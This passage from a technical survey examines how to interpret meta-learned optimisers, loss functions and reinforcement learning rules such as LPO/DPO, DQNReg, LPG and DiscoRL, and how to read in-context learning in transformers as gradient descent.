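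Even a successful search might not reveal the rule's objective. An optimiser's behaviour depends on the loss, so trajectories recorded on one loss can only yield a Lyapunov function for training on that loss. Lion's Lyapunov function is more informative because the loss appears in it as a symbol, and the same formula works for every sufficiently smooth loss. To get a comparable result, a search would have to include the value of the loss among its building blocks and test each candidate on many losses.

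These methods are therefore not yet suitable for rules encoded by large networks. They could be useful once someone has reduced such a rule to a few variables, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues did with a partly trained optimiser. But that reduction did not hold for the fully trained version, so a Lyapunov function for the reduced rule would not have covered whatever gave that version its advantage.

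## Learned loss functions rewritten as formulas

A learned loss function is easier to reduce to a few variables than a large learned optimiser, because it can influence training only through its derivative with respect to the model's output. By the chain rule, the gradient for the model's parameters is this derivative multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters, which doesn't depend on the loss. The loss's derivative sets how strongly training pushes each output up or down. Describing it for every input therefore describes everything the loss does, and in several cases researchers have done so in a line or two.

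### PPO and its penalty

The best-documented case starts from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used hand-written reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO collects data with its current policy and then takes several gradient steps on that data. Each action has an advantage A, an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Each action also has a ratio r, its probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the old policy that collected the data. Increasing the average of rA makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. But the advantages were estimated for the old policy, so they become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it.

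PPO deals with this by clipping. In a typical setting, a good action gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a bad action gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%. One can write the same rule as a penalty:

rA − max(0, (r − clip(r))A),

where clip(r) is r confined to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. At r = 1.5 and A = 1, the penalty is 0.3, which cancels everything the agent would have gained by going beyond 1.2.

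*Mirror Learning* (2022) calls a penalty of this kind a drift function. In mirror learning, each update picks the policy with the highest expected advantage minus drift, within some neighbourhood of the old policy. If the drift function meets two conditions, the return never falls from one update to the next and converges to the best possible return:

1. The drift is never negative, and it is zero when the new policy equals the old one.
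2. Its gradient is also zero at that point.

The first condition ensures that the best policy in the neighbourhood has a non-negative expected advantage over the old one. Keeping the old policy scores zero, because its average advantage over itself and its drift are both zero. The best policy must therefore score at least zero, so its expected advantage is at least as large as its drift, which is never negative. The second condition prevents the drift from cancelling the gain from a very small improvement. A drift function doesn't have to be convex or measure a distance, so there are infinitely many possible choices. The guarantee assumes exact advantages and exact maximisation, but real agents use estimated advantages and take a few gradient steps.

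### A drift function found by evolution

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) searched for a better drift function than PPO's, using a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its eight inputs are 1 − r, log r, the squares of both, and each of these four multiplied by A. All eight are zero when r = 1, and the network has no constant terms, so its raw output is also zero there. The last step subtracts a millionth from the raw output and replaces any negative result with zero, so the penalty is zero in a small region around r = 1.

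*Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024), which builds on this design, also states that the inputs and architecture guarantee the drift conditions. But the flat region can be extremely narrow, ending a millionth away from r = 1 if the raw output rises with a slope of 1. Under these conditions, the search can therefore still find almost any penalty that is never negative and starts from zero, and the conditions don't help predict which one it will find.

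The outer loop was an evolution strategy. In each of 672 generations, it used 32 variants of the network to train agents for 30 million steps each on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and scored each variant by the final policy's return. To help the search, Lu and colleagues added PPO's penalty to the network's raw output. They called the result Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO). A version without the added penalty trained for two days on 350 TPUs but performed much worse. Like PPO, it had learned to stop changing an action's probability once the ratio of new to old probability reached a fixed limit, but it did so only for bad actions.

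This case differs from the learned rewards and optimisers in earlier sections because the implicit objective was known before the search began. In theory, every valid drift function gives a rule that improves expected return, so the remaining question was how this one does it.

### Two lines in place of a network

Lu and colleagues plotted the derivative of the objective with respect to r, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers an action's probability, over a range of ratios and advantages. For bad actions, the derivative changes sign once the probability has fallen far enough, so training raises it again, an effect they call rollback. For good actions, the derivative shrinks gradually as the probability rises, and sooner when the advantage is very large. They suggest this is useful because extreme advantages may be estimation errors. The plot also had narrow spikes near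 r = 1, but adding these to their formula didn't improve performance, so they treated them as probable artefacts of the network.

They then wrote a formula with the two main features:

f(r, A) = max(0, (r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A/2)) if A ≥ 0,

f(r, A) = max(0, log(r)A − 0.6 tanh(log(r)A/0.6)) if A < 0.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is nearly a straight line close to zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The two terms in each branch therefore almost cancel near r = 1, and the penalty grows only with the cube of the distance from 1. This lets the formula satisfy the drift conditions without an artificial flat region. Lu and colleagues named the algorithm Discovered Policy Optimisation, or DPO. The abbreviation more often stands for Direct Preference Optimisation, an unrelated method for training language models on human preferences.

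For a good action with A = 1 whose probability has doubled (r = 2), the penalty is 1 − 2 tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.08, and the push has fallen from 1 at the start of the update to 0.79. PPO would have stopped pushing at r = 1.2. For an action with A = 3 at the same ratio, the push has fallen from 3 to 0.54.

For a bad action with A = −1 whose probability has halved, the penalty is 0.69 − 0.6 tanh(1.16) ≈ 0.20 and the push is +0.34, so training raises the probability of an action estimated to be bad. The push changes sign at about r = 0.56 for A = −1, 0.70 for A = −2 and 0.22 for A = −0.2. The formula therefore reduces the probability of very bad actions less per update than that of slightly bad ones. This is easy to miss on a heat map and would look like a mistake in hand-written code, but it makes sense if extreme estimates of A are often wrong.

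In tests on simulated robots, with ten runs per environment, DPO performed as well as the network, and both beat PPO in most environments. All three algorithms used settings that people had chosen for PPO, so the comparison was fair to PPO. The formula contains only rollback and the fading push, so these two features are enough to explain the network's advantage over PPO in those tests. Lu and colleagues warn that the search may have adapted to details of the PPO code it was built on, which favours speed over data efficiency.

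"Discovered Policy Optimisation" also concludes that LPO "has implicitly discovered entropy maximisation", because its policies stayed more random than PPO's during training on Ant. That describes how the policies behaved during training, but LPO's objective doesn't reward randomness. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. With an explicit entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy takes the better action only 73% of the time. A mirror learning rule such as LPO has no such bonus, so it should end up taking the better action every time. Rollback doesn't prevent this, because it limits the change relative to the old policy, which is replaced after each update. If an action kept an advantage of −1 and each update went as far as the point where the objective stops pushing the action's probability down and starts pushing it up, ten updates would reduce that probability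 to 0.3% of its original value.

### What other learned losses contain

The loss networks in ML³, a method from Bechtle and colleagues, show why some learned losses are hard to rewrite as formulas. One of these networks created a single smooth basin in the space of the student's parameters, but the network receives only the true value and the prediction. The basin's shape therefore depends on the student and the data as well as on the loss, and the same network could produce a different surface for a different student.

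In another application, Bechtle and colleagues trained a loss for robot control using a learned model of how the system responds to actions. The loss could then train new policies without that model, and they infer that the loss network had learned to represent the model's gradients implicitly. They also showed that adding extra rewards to the outer score can produce a loss that encourages exploration even after those rewards are removed. A formula fitted to such a loss would combine the goal, facts about the robot and incentives to explore without distinguishing them.

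A short formula can also be misleading. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched over losses for agents that learn action values, and one of the results was DQNReg:

L = (Q − Y)² + 0.1Q,

where Q is the estimated value of the action taken and Y is the usual bootstrapped target. The first term is the standard loss. The second penalises high value estimates, which seems sensible because agents of this kind tend to overestimate values.

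The DQNReg loss is (Q − Y)² + 0.1Q, where Q is the predicted value and Y is the target. Its derivative with respect to Q is 2(Q − Y) + 0.1, which equals 2(Q − (Y − 0.05)). This is the gradient the standard loss would give if every reward were 0.05 lower, so DQNReg is ordinary value learning with a penalty of 0.05 per step. In a task that never ends, with a discount of 0.99, the penalty is the same as potential shaping with a potential of 5 in every state, so it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In a task that can end, it favours finishing sooner. Suppose an agent can end an episode now for a reward of 1 or wait one step for 1.03. With a discount of 0.99, the original reward makes waiting slightly better, at 1.02 against 1. The penalty makes ending now better, at 0.95 against 0.92. Interpreting the 0.1Q term as a cure for overestimation would not have revealed this change in the agent's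 preferences.

Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, analysed losses from a two-stage search in which genetic programming finds the form of a loss and gradient descent then tunes its constants. Two of the learned classification losses looked quite different when plotted. One resembled cross-entropy, the standard loss −log f, where f is the probability that the model gives to the right class. The other gave a higher loss to some confident correct predictions than to less confident ones. Yet after simplification, both had the form

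φ₀|log(φ₁f)|.

The first constant only scales the loss, so it acts like a learning rate. The second, φ₁, changes which prediction minimises the loss. With φ₁ = 1, the loss is cross-entropy, which always pushes f, the predicted probability of the right class, towards 1. With φ₁ = 1.1, the loss is zero at f = 0.91 and rises beyond it, so training pushes predictions above that value back down. Raymond connects this to label smoothing, which lowers the target for the right class and spreads the difference over all classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the right class is also 0.91. The two losses still differ, because only label smoothing specifies how to divide the remaining 0.09 among the other classes.

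The thesis also tests two earlier explanations for the success of learned losses. One is that they lead to flatter regions of the loss surface, where models are thought to generalise better. Raymond found flatter regions with one image network but sometimes sharper ones with another. The other is that a learned loss merely corrects a badly chosen learning rate. This accounted for part of the gain when the rate was too low, but the learned loss still did better when the rate was close to the best value. The algebra also led to a new hand-written loss that imitates label smoothing, and the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of classes.

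### What a fitted formula leaves out

Lu and colleagues worked out their formulas by hand, as did Raymond. Symbolic distillation fits the formula automatically. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* compares it with leaving the rule as a network, copying that network into another one, and asking a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose code. The language model was given a hand-written algorithm to start from and the results of its earlier proposals.

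The study applies these methods to LPO's drift function and several other rules. One is a simple learned optimiser that receives each parameter, its gradient and several running averages of past gradients. Another is OPEN, an optimiser for reinforcement learning that also receives signals such as how far training has progressed and how inactive a neuron has become.

| Rule | Formula fitted to the network | Code from the language model |
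|---|---|---|
| LPO's drift function | About as good as the network | Worse on the training tasks, best on new ones |
| Simple optimiser | Poor; one version produced invalid numbers on new tasks | Best by far |
| OPEN without memory | Failed; the formulas were almost constant | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | Not attempted | Better than the network on new tasks, but nearly identical to Adam |

The fitted formulas worked only for the drift function, where everything depends on r and A. The simple optimiser's eight inputs were already too many. A formula for a rule with memory would need the inputs from many past steps. With 19 inputs per step and a window of 20 steps, that is 380 variables, so the researchers didn't try. This also rules out formulas for Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL, which define their own predictions, at least with current methods.

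A formula that fits well may still be hard to read. The researchers rate the interpretability of fitted formulas as medium because the search tends to insert many constants that obscure what the formula does. Raymond's two losses show that deleting the constants doesn't solve the problem. The software can select a formula that balances accuracy against length, but in this study the formulas with the closest fit consistently trained better agents.

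A close fit can also lose properties that matter for a proof. Adding 0.001(r − 1) to a valid drift function would hardly affect the average error, but its gradient at r = 1 would no longer be zero, so the guarantee would no longer apply. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a form that meets the conditions exactly and checking it by hand. They also left out the spikes, which an automatic fit would have tried to reproduce. The performance test supports this choice, but omitting the spikes means that DPO replaces the network rather than describing it exactly.

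The language model's code was rated the most interpretable, partly because the model explains its proposals in plain language. But much of that code was readable because it stayed close to algorithms that people had already written. Its drift functions resembled PPO, and the researchers attribute the functions' good performance on new tasks to this resemblance. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers ran each search only once.

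### Code written by language models

More recent work gives language models more freedom, and some of the code they write is readable but not easy to understand. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, which generates tasks in which a language model agent has to write part of a machine learning algorithm. The agents usually failed to beat standard hand-written components, but the researchers picked out one loss, written for training language models, that worked especially well on new data.

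The loss subtracts 0.1 from the model's score for the right next word, then multiplies the scores for all possible next words by 10. It then computes cross-entropy with a label smoothing of 0.05 and adds 0.01 times the entropy of the original, unmultiplied predictions. Goldie and colleagues describe the loss as encouraging and penalising certainty at the same time. Label smoothing discourages certainty, while the entropy term encourages it, because more certain predictions have lower entropy.

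In a simple example, the label smoothing term has far more effect than the entropy term. Suppose the vocabulary has two words and the same word always follows a given context. Label smoothing alone would lead to a probability of 97.5% for that word, and the entropy term raises this by only about 0.01 percentage points. The subtraction of 0.1 and the factor of 10 matter much more. If, after training, we remove the subtraction, the same scores give 99.1%. If we also remove the factor of 10, they give 61%. Whether the loss produces a confident model therefore depends on how people convert the model's scores into probabilities after training, which is not part of the loss.

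In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus rewrite and combine whole update rules over ten generations. To encourage new ideas, they told the models not to use value functions, policy gradients and several other familiar methods. They scored each rule on five tasks, with five runs per task. The score for a run was the highest return the agent reached at any point in training.

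The descriptions of the two best rules are not a reliable guide to what they do. CG-FPD stands for "Confidence-Guided Forward Policy Distillation" in the main text but "Cross-Entropy Guided Fractal Plan Distillation" in the appendix. The second name is more accurate in one respect, since the rule refines its plans with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples plans and shifts towards the best ones. The instructions had explicitly forbidden this method, so they are not a reliable account of what the rule contains either.

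CG-FPD learns a model of the environment, uses it to simulate short sequences of actions, and trains the policy to imitate the first action of the best sequences. A sequence's score is the sum of its predicted rewards, plus a bonus for each step on which the episode is unlikely to end, minus a penalty for inconsistent predictions. This looks like a readable objective of collecting reward and keeping the episode going.

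On mountain car, however, that objective favours the wrong behaviour. Every step there gives a reward of −1, including the last, and the episode ends early only when the car reaches the goal. The planner first subtracts the median reward, so the normalised reward is 0 at every step. This leaves the survival bonus, which discourages reaching the goal, and the consistency penalty, which is unrelated to it. Yet the best CG-FPD agents reached the goal in about 106 steps on average, compared with 128 for PPO.

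The readable score cannot explain this result. The full loss has several other terms, including one that encourages diversity, and these may make the car move enough to reach the goal. The tuned weight on the survival bonus may also be very small. The scoring method could help too, because Sygkounas and colleagues evaluated agents every 5,000 steps. A run of 500,000 steps therefore gives an agent 100 chances to find a good policy, and losing that policy later doesn't lower its score. They report that performance often rose and fell during training.

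One could find out by deleting the survival bonus and training again, then doing the same for the diversity term. Such tests are much easier with code than with a network, because one can change a single term and leave everything else alone. Sygkounas and colleagues ran one, adding an estimate of long-term value to CG-FPD's planning score. This made the results more consistent between runs but lowered the best return on all three tasks they tried, including mountain car, where the average fell from −105.8 to −122.1.

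## Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL, rules that define their own predictions

Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) and DiscoRL are reinforcement learning rules implemented as neural networks, so unlike CG-FPD they have no separate terms to delete. They are also harder to interpret because part of each network's input is a vector whose meaning depends on the network itself.

### Predictions without an assigned meaning

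A value function estimates expected return only because designers chose a training target that makes it do so. In LPG and DiscoRL, the agent outputs a policy and a prediction vector, and a meta-network sets the targets for both, so designers don't specify what the vector should predict.

Suppose the vector has two numbers, and the agent moves along the corridor from A to B to a goal, with a reward of 1 for the last move. If the target for the first number is the reward plus 0.9 times the same number at the next state, it settles at 0.9 at A and 1 at B, which is the ordinary value. If the target for the second number is the entropy of the policy at the next state, it comes to predict how random the agent's choice of action will be one step later. The meta-network also has to learn how to use these numbers when it sets the policy's targets. Until it does, better predictions don't raise the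 return, so the outer loop gets little guidance on what the agent should predict.

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave LPG's agents a prediction vector y of 30 numbers that add up to 1. One update works like this:

1. The agent acts for 20 steps with its current policy π.
2. The meta-network reads these steps backwards, from the last to the first. For each step it receives the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode ended, the probability of the chosen action, and the prediction vectors for the current and next states.
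3. It outputs a number π̂, which determines how strongly to raise or lower the probability of the chosen action, and a target ŷ for the prediction vector.
4. The agent's parameters move in the direction π̂∇log π(a|s) − α∇KL(y(s)‖ŷ), where KL measures how far the prediction is from its target and α is the weight on this part of the update.

The meta-network never receives the observation or the identity of the action, so the same rule can train agents with different observation and action spaces. The outer loop adjusts the meta-network after every five agent updates to raise the agents' return. Its objective also includes terms that encourage varied policies and predictions and penalise large targets, because meta-training was unstable without them.

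Lu and colleagues could plot their drift function because its inputs, the probability ratio and the advantage, mean the same thing in every task. To plot LPG's response to a reward, an analyst would have to hold two 30-number vectors fixed at values that arise only when the rule is running. The individual numbers also have no fixed meaning, because swapping two of them throughout the meta-network, in both its inputs and the targets it outputs, gives different weights that train agents equally well. A claim like "the seventh number tracks rewards" is therefore unsafe, for the same reason that "the agent earns reward at B" was unsafe for a shaped reward.

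### From toy environments to Atari

LPG was meta-trained on 15 toy environments. Ten are grid worlds where agents collect objects worth 1 or −1, some of which can end the episode or reappear later. The other five are chains of up to 50 steps in which the first action decides whether the final reward is 1 or −1. Some chains also give random rewards along the way, unrelated to the agent's actions. Meta-training took about 10 billion steps of interaction and 24 hours on 16 TPU cores.

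The resulting rule outperformed A2C, a standard hand-written algorithm with a value function, on most of the toy environments. Oh and colleagues then used it to train new agents on 57 Atari games, which have far more complex observations, and the agents exceeded human performance on 14 of them. LPG beat A2C on a few Atari games, such as Tutankham, but did worse overall. Transfer improved as the researchers added toy environments, especially the chain environments.

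LPG's transfer from toy environments to Atari is impressive, but Oh and colleagues used two of the Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, to choose the best version of the rule and its settings. They also added a hand-designed baseline to the agents' updates, which slightly improved performance.

### What LPG's predictions encode

Oh and colleagues studied the predictions by holding a policy fixed in a grid world and letting LPG update only the prediction vector. Some of the vector's 30 numbers became large near rewarding objects, and these large values spread to neighbouring positions, as value estimates do. They then trained a probe to predict the true values of states from the vector, for discount factors between 0.9 and 0.995, and tested it on ten new grid worlds.

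At LPG's own discount of 0.995, the probe was almost as accurate as a value function from TD(λ), a standard form of temporal-difference learning. At lower discounts, it was more accurate than a probe that received only the TD(λ) value.

A single value can't do this because it mixes near and distant rewards. With a discount of 0.995, a reward of 1 ten steps away and a reward of 1.22 fifty steps away both give a value of 0.95. With a discount of 0.9, their values are 0.35 and 0.006. Any vector that records several facts about future rewards could therefore beat a single number in this test. Training the same probe on predictions from an untrained meta-network would be a useful control, because its random targets also depend on rewards and might carry some of the same information.

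LPG also can't use everything the probe can read from the full prediction vector, which might include values at five different discounts. In the published design, a small network compresses each state's vector from 30 numbers to one before passing it to the recurrent part of the meta-network. A probe trained on that one number would be more informative. If the number closely matched the value at a discount of 0.995, LPG would be using its predictions much like an ordinary value function, and the extra information about short horizons might be a by-product.

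Oh and colleagues also checked whether the predictions converge. They started from two random sets of predictions in each of 128 grid worlds, and LPG brought both sets to almost the same values. The design doesn't guarantee this, since a learned rule could make its predictions cycle or diverge. However, a rule that always gave the same useless target would also converge, so this result is informative mainly in combination with the value probe. They also kept the policy fixed, whereas in real training the policy and predictions keep changing each other.

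### Does LPG bootstrap?

The best evidence that LPG bootstraps comes from considering the value probe together with the length of the trajectories the meta-network receives. For a constant stream of rewards and a discount of 0.9, the next 20 steps account for 88% of the value. The meta-network receives these rewards directly, so short-horizon values need hardly any bootstrapping. With a discount of 0.995, the next 20 steps account for only about 10%. If the test used 20-step trajectories, as in training, most of the information needed for an accurate value must have come from predictions already made for later states. This evidence is stronger than Xu and colleagues' inference from perfect play at Catch because it concerns the predictions themselves.

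It is less clear how much performance LPG would lose without bootstrapping, because Oh and colleagues didn't test that. Their closest comparison is LPG-V, which learns how to update the policy but uses a TD(λ) value function in place of predictions whose meaning is learned. LPG-V did much worse than LPG and was not clearly better than A2C. But TD(λ) also bootstraps, so the comparison measures the benefit of learning what to predict.

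To test this directly, one could replace the prediction for the state after the last of the 20 steps with a constant, then train agents on chains of different lengths. If the account above is right, agents should still solve chains shorter than 20 steps but fail on chains of 50 steps.

### DiscoRL

Oh and colleagues (2025) scaled up this approach at Google DeepMind. They trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games, then Disco103 on those games plus the ProcGen and DMLab-30 collections. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), Disco57 reached its best version after about 600 million steps per game, and Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores.

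| | LPG | DiscoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Free predictions | 30 numbers | Vectors of 600 numbers |
| Value function with a fixed meaning | No | Yes |
| Memory | Within one stretch of experience | Also across the agent's updates |
| Environments in the outer loop | 15 toy environments | 57, then 103 |
| Steps of interaction | About 10 billion | About 34 billion (Disco57) |
| Computation | 384 TPU core-hours | About 123,000 TPU core-hours (Disco103) |

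DiscoRL has more built-in structure than LPG because it uses a value function. Asystemoffields's *disco-103*, a conversion of the released weights to another software library, lists the inputs to the 754,778-parameter meta-network as the agent's policy, rewards, advantages and auxiliary predictions. Advantages normally depend on value estimates, so an analyst has to separate the contribution of the value function from that of the predictions that have no preset meaning.

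Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL outperformed or matched leading algorithms on several demanding benchmarks. New agents trained with Disco57 also did well on ProcGen and DMLab-30, which were not used to train the rule. Disco103 was trained on both, so they can't test whether it transfers to new environments, and the researchers instead evaluated both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They also found that performance rose with the number and variety of training environments, and that the rule worked for agents much larger than those used to train it.

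Results with small agents are more mixed. Gaspard used Disco103 to train agents for 4 million steps on two simple control problems and four Atari games, in which the agents read the console's memory instead of its images. On average, they scored higher than DQN, an older hand-written algorithm, on Qbert and Seaquest but lower on the other four tasks. This doesn't contradict the developers' results, which came from large agents tested on images with up to 200 million steps.

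Gaspard also repeated the search on a small scale, using 16 environments made from random neural networks, and compared the result with the same meta-network before training. The trained rule produced better agents on all 26 games tested, while the untrained one was close to random play on the generated games. The untrained network could also serve as a control for probes. If future rewards were just as easy to read from its predictions, then finding them in the trained network's predictions would reveal little about what the outer loop had discovered.

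### Large rewards and policy entropy

Oh and colleagues say in one sentence on their project page that DiscoRL's predictions identify important upcoming events on moderate timescales, "such as future policy entropies and large-reward events", and refer readers to the journal article for details. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, notes that the developers analysed the predictions and bootstrapping of Disco57. Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025), the official code release, includes weights only for Disco103. Other researchers can therefore look for the same information in Disco103, but they can't repeat the analysis on Disco57 from the released files.

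The predictions may not add anything to what the meta-network already has. Policies usually become less random during training, and a policy that is random now will probably still be random a few steps later. A probe could therefore predict future entropy quite well from a vector that only reflects current entropy, which the meta-network can compute from the policy. To check this, researchers could compare the probe with one that reads only the current policy, using agents at the same stage of training. They could compare a probe for large rewards with one that reads the ordinary value estimate.

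Even if the predictions passed these comparisons, the rule might not use the information in them. Studies of other networks have found both outcomes. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes probes that read which digits already appear in each row, column and box of a puzzle grid. Overwriting the corresponding directions in the network's internal values changed its preferred next move in 99% of cases, so the network was using them. *Reading the Room* (2026) studied a recurrent network that predicts how an environment will change. A direction in the network's memory marked situations where its predictions were unreliable, but editing that direction showed that it did not cause the unreliability.

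*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) derives two reasons why editing a network can have a different effect from the one a probe implies. The edit may change parts of the network that the probe doesn't read, or the size of the edit may be correlated across inputs with the network's sensitivity to it. Shifting the predictions by a fixed amount avoids the second problem, but setting them to zero does not.

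### Interventions on the released weights

Luo's interventions on Disco103 are the most detailed published, but they target its memory rather than its predictions. This memory is a recurrent state that the meta-network carries over from one agent update to the next. Luo multiplied the rewards in Catch by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and tested the rule both with its memory intact and with the state reset to zero after every update while the agent continued to learn. The rule trained good agents over the whole range with its memory intact, but only at factors between 1 and 1,000 when the state was reset.

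Luo also moved the rule's memory from one training run to another. With rewards at a thousandth of their normal size, a new agent scored 0.93 out of 1 when the rule used a fixed memory from a run with equally small rewards. It scored 0.02 when the fixed memory came from a run with rewards a million times larger, and 0.53 when the rule could update that memory.

These experiments show that the memory contains something specific to the size of the rewards and that the rule uses it, which a probe alone could not have established. The effect depends on the task, since in a simplified version of Breakout the rule coped with all five reward sizes tested even without its memory. The results also don't identify the rule's objective. Rescaling rewards doesn't change which policy is best, so the memory affects how well the rule learns to obtain reward, which is consistent with many objectives.

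The evidence on the auxiliary predictions is thinner. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) paired agents with partners that were also learning, and switched off the loss that trains the auxiliary predictions. The agents' policies became less random and their gradients grew larger. Luo and Li conclude that the predictions help keep policies from settling too early.

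Luo and Li partly accept another explanation. The predictions and the policy share layers of the agent's network, so training the predictions changes the policy even if the meta-network doesn't use them. Luo and Li also report that the predictions were almost uniform, which would mean they carried very little information. But the reported entropy of 8.485 can't be right for the 600 categories they describe, because the maximum is ln 600, or about 6.4. This discrepancy makes it hard to say what their experiment removed.

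A cleaner test would leave the agent's training alone and change only the meta-network's inputs. Researchers could swap in prediction vectors from other states in the same batch, so that each vector looks normal but describes the wrong state. If the policy targets hardly changed, the rule would not be using the predictions much, even if a probe could decode information from them. If the targets did change, researchers could then shift the vectors along the direction that a probe associates with large rewards, and compare the effect with shifts of the same size in random directions. Neither preprint includes such a test in its main experiments.

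Removing bootstrapping from DiscoRL would take more care than in LPG, because information about distant rewards can also reach the policy through the value estimate. Researchers would need to block the free predictions alone, the value estimates alone, and both together, on tasks where the reward arrives after the stretch of experience that the meta-network reads. Asystemoffields' example code uses stretches of 29 steps, so delays of 15 and 60 steps would be a sensible comparison. The official release includes code for training agents on Catch, so a small group could run experiments of this size.

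### From a correlate to an objective

If a shift towards "high future entropy" weakened the policy targets, the rule might be steering agents away from states where they will be undecided. It might also be taking smaller steps where the agent's behaviour hasn't settled, a sensible precaution for a rule that optimises only return. The prediction would carry the same information in both cases, so knowing what it correlates with isn't enough to identify the rule's objective.

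Choices between options with equal expected returns would provide more direct evidence. To test for a preference about entropy, researchers could let an agent choose between a room where any action is rewarded and a room where only one particular action is. The second room's reward would have to be slightly higher to offset the extra mistakes agents would make there while learning. A test for large rewards is simpler. An action that gives a reward of 10 one time in ten has the same expected return as an action that always gives 1, so agents that consistently chose the first action would be giving extra weight to large rewards.

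The hand-written part of DiscoRL could instead push agents to avoid the gamble. Luo explains that the value function compresses a positive return x to √(x + 1) − 1 + 0.001x, averages the results and then reverses the compression. For the gamble, a payment of 10 becomes 2.33, the average is 0.233, and reversing the compression gives a value of 0.52. The certain payment keeps its value of 1. The meta-network may have learned to correct this bias, but if agents avoided the gamble, the cause could be the value function rather than anything the outer loop discovered. Repeating the test without the compression would help distinguish these explanations. Luo has already trained agents on Catch with a linear value function, and they scored as well as agents with the default.

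## Transformers that learn from examples in the prompt

LPG and DiscoRL change the parameters of a separate agent. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn a new task without changing any parameters, which is called in-context learning. If its prompt contains a few inputs with their correct outputs, followed by a new input, it can often predict the missing output, and its predictions tend to improve with more examples. The network stores what it learns about the task only in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt.

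*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that a transformer learning from examples in its prompt looks, on the surface, like an ordinary learning algorithm, since both take a training set and return predictions. But the transformer learned its procedure during training, whereas people write ordinary learning algorithms. Training the transformer's weights is the outer loop, and processing one prompt is the inner loop.

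Much of the research uses linear regression. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each prompt has its own random list of 20 hidden weights, and each output is the weighted sum of 20 inputs. Least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error, is the best possible method for this task. Any network that predicts almost perfectly must therefore closely match least squares, so we can learn little about how it works from good predictions alone.

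### One attention layer as one gradient step

A transformer represents each item in its prompt as a list of numbers, called a token here. To update each token, an attention layer computes a query for that token, and a key and a value for every token it can read from. The product of the query and a key determines how much of the matching value the layer adds to the token being updated. Standard transformers use the softmax function to turn these products into positive weights that sum to 1, while linear attention uses the products directly.

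von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, constructed weights with which one linear attention layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent on a squared error. Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3. A linear model predicts wx, and the loss is ½Σ(wx − y)². Starting from w = 0, the gradient is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. A step of size 0.1 changes w to 1, so the prediction at 3 is 3.

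The attention layer gets the same answer without computing w. The keys are the example inputs, the values are the example outputs, and the query is the new input. The layer adds up 2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = 30 and multiplies by 0.1, which gives 3. Gradient descent sums over the examples and then multiplies by the new input, whereas attention multiplies by the new input before summing.

Each further step needs another layer. The first layer also subtracts the current predictions from the example outputs, which leaves 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2. The second layer fits these remainders and adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 to the prediction, raising it to 4.5. In this example, each layer halves the distance to the correct answer, 6.

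The outer loop can tune the step size, but one step size has to suit every prompt. Each step multiplies the error in w by 1 − 0.1 × 5, where 0.1 is the step size and 5 is the sum of the squared inputs. A step size of 0.2 would solve this prompt in one step. On the examples (2, 4) and (3, 6), where the sum is 13, it would multiply the error by −1.6, making it larger.

### Comparing trained networks with the construction

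The construction proves only that a transformer can perform gradient descent. To test whether training produces this behaviour, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks, mostly with ten inputs and ten examples. They compared it with the constructed layer, whose step size they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. The two layers made almost the same predictions, which also changed in almost the same way when the new input changed.

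Two different procedures could still agree this well, so the researchers ran three more tests. They averaged the trained and constructed weights, after correcting for scale, and the averaged layer performed equally well. They drew inputs from ranges not used in training, and the errors of both layers grew in the same way. They applied each layer repeatedly with a smaller step, and the loss fell at the same rate for both. The second test is the most informative, because an exact least squares solver would not have failed on larger inputs.

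However, *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one layer of linear attention can do no better than a gradient step in this kind of setting. The match therefore reflects the limits of the architecture and doesn't show that deeper transformers would also learn gradient descent.

Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. A variant called GD++, which also rescales the inputs at each step, described them better. The rescaling shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. With a rescaling strength of 0.1, GD++ multiplies the inputs by 0.6 in the first direction and 0.9 in the second, and the curvatures become 1.44 and 0.81. Their ratio falls from 4 to 1.8, so a single step size suits both directions much better.

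With the step size and rescaling strength tuned for each layer, GD++ matched a five-layer network almost perfectly. But averaging the weights of the two now raised the loss, at least with the simple correction that had worked for one layer. Agreement was also worse in networks with softmax attention and normalisation, which are closer to the transformers people use.

### Textbook algorithms and probes

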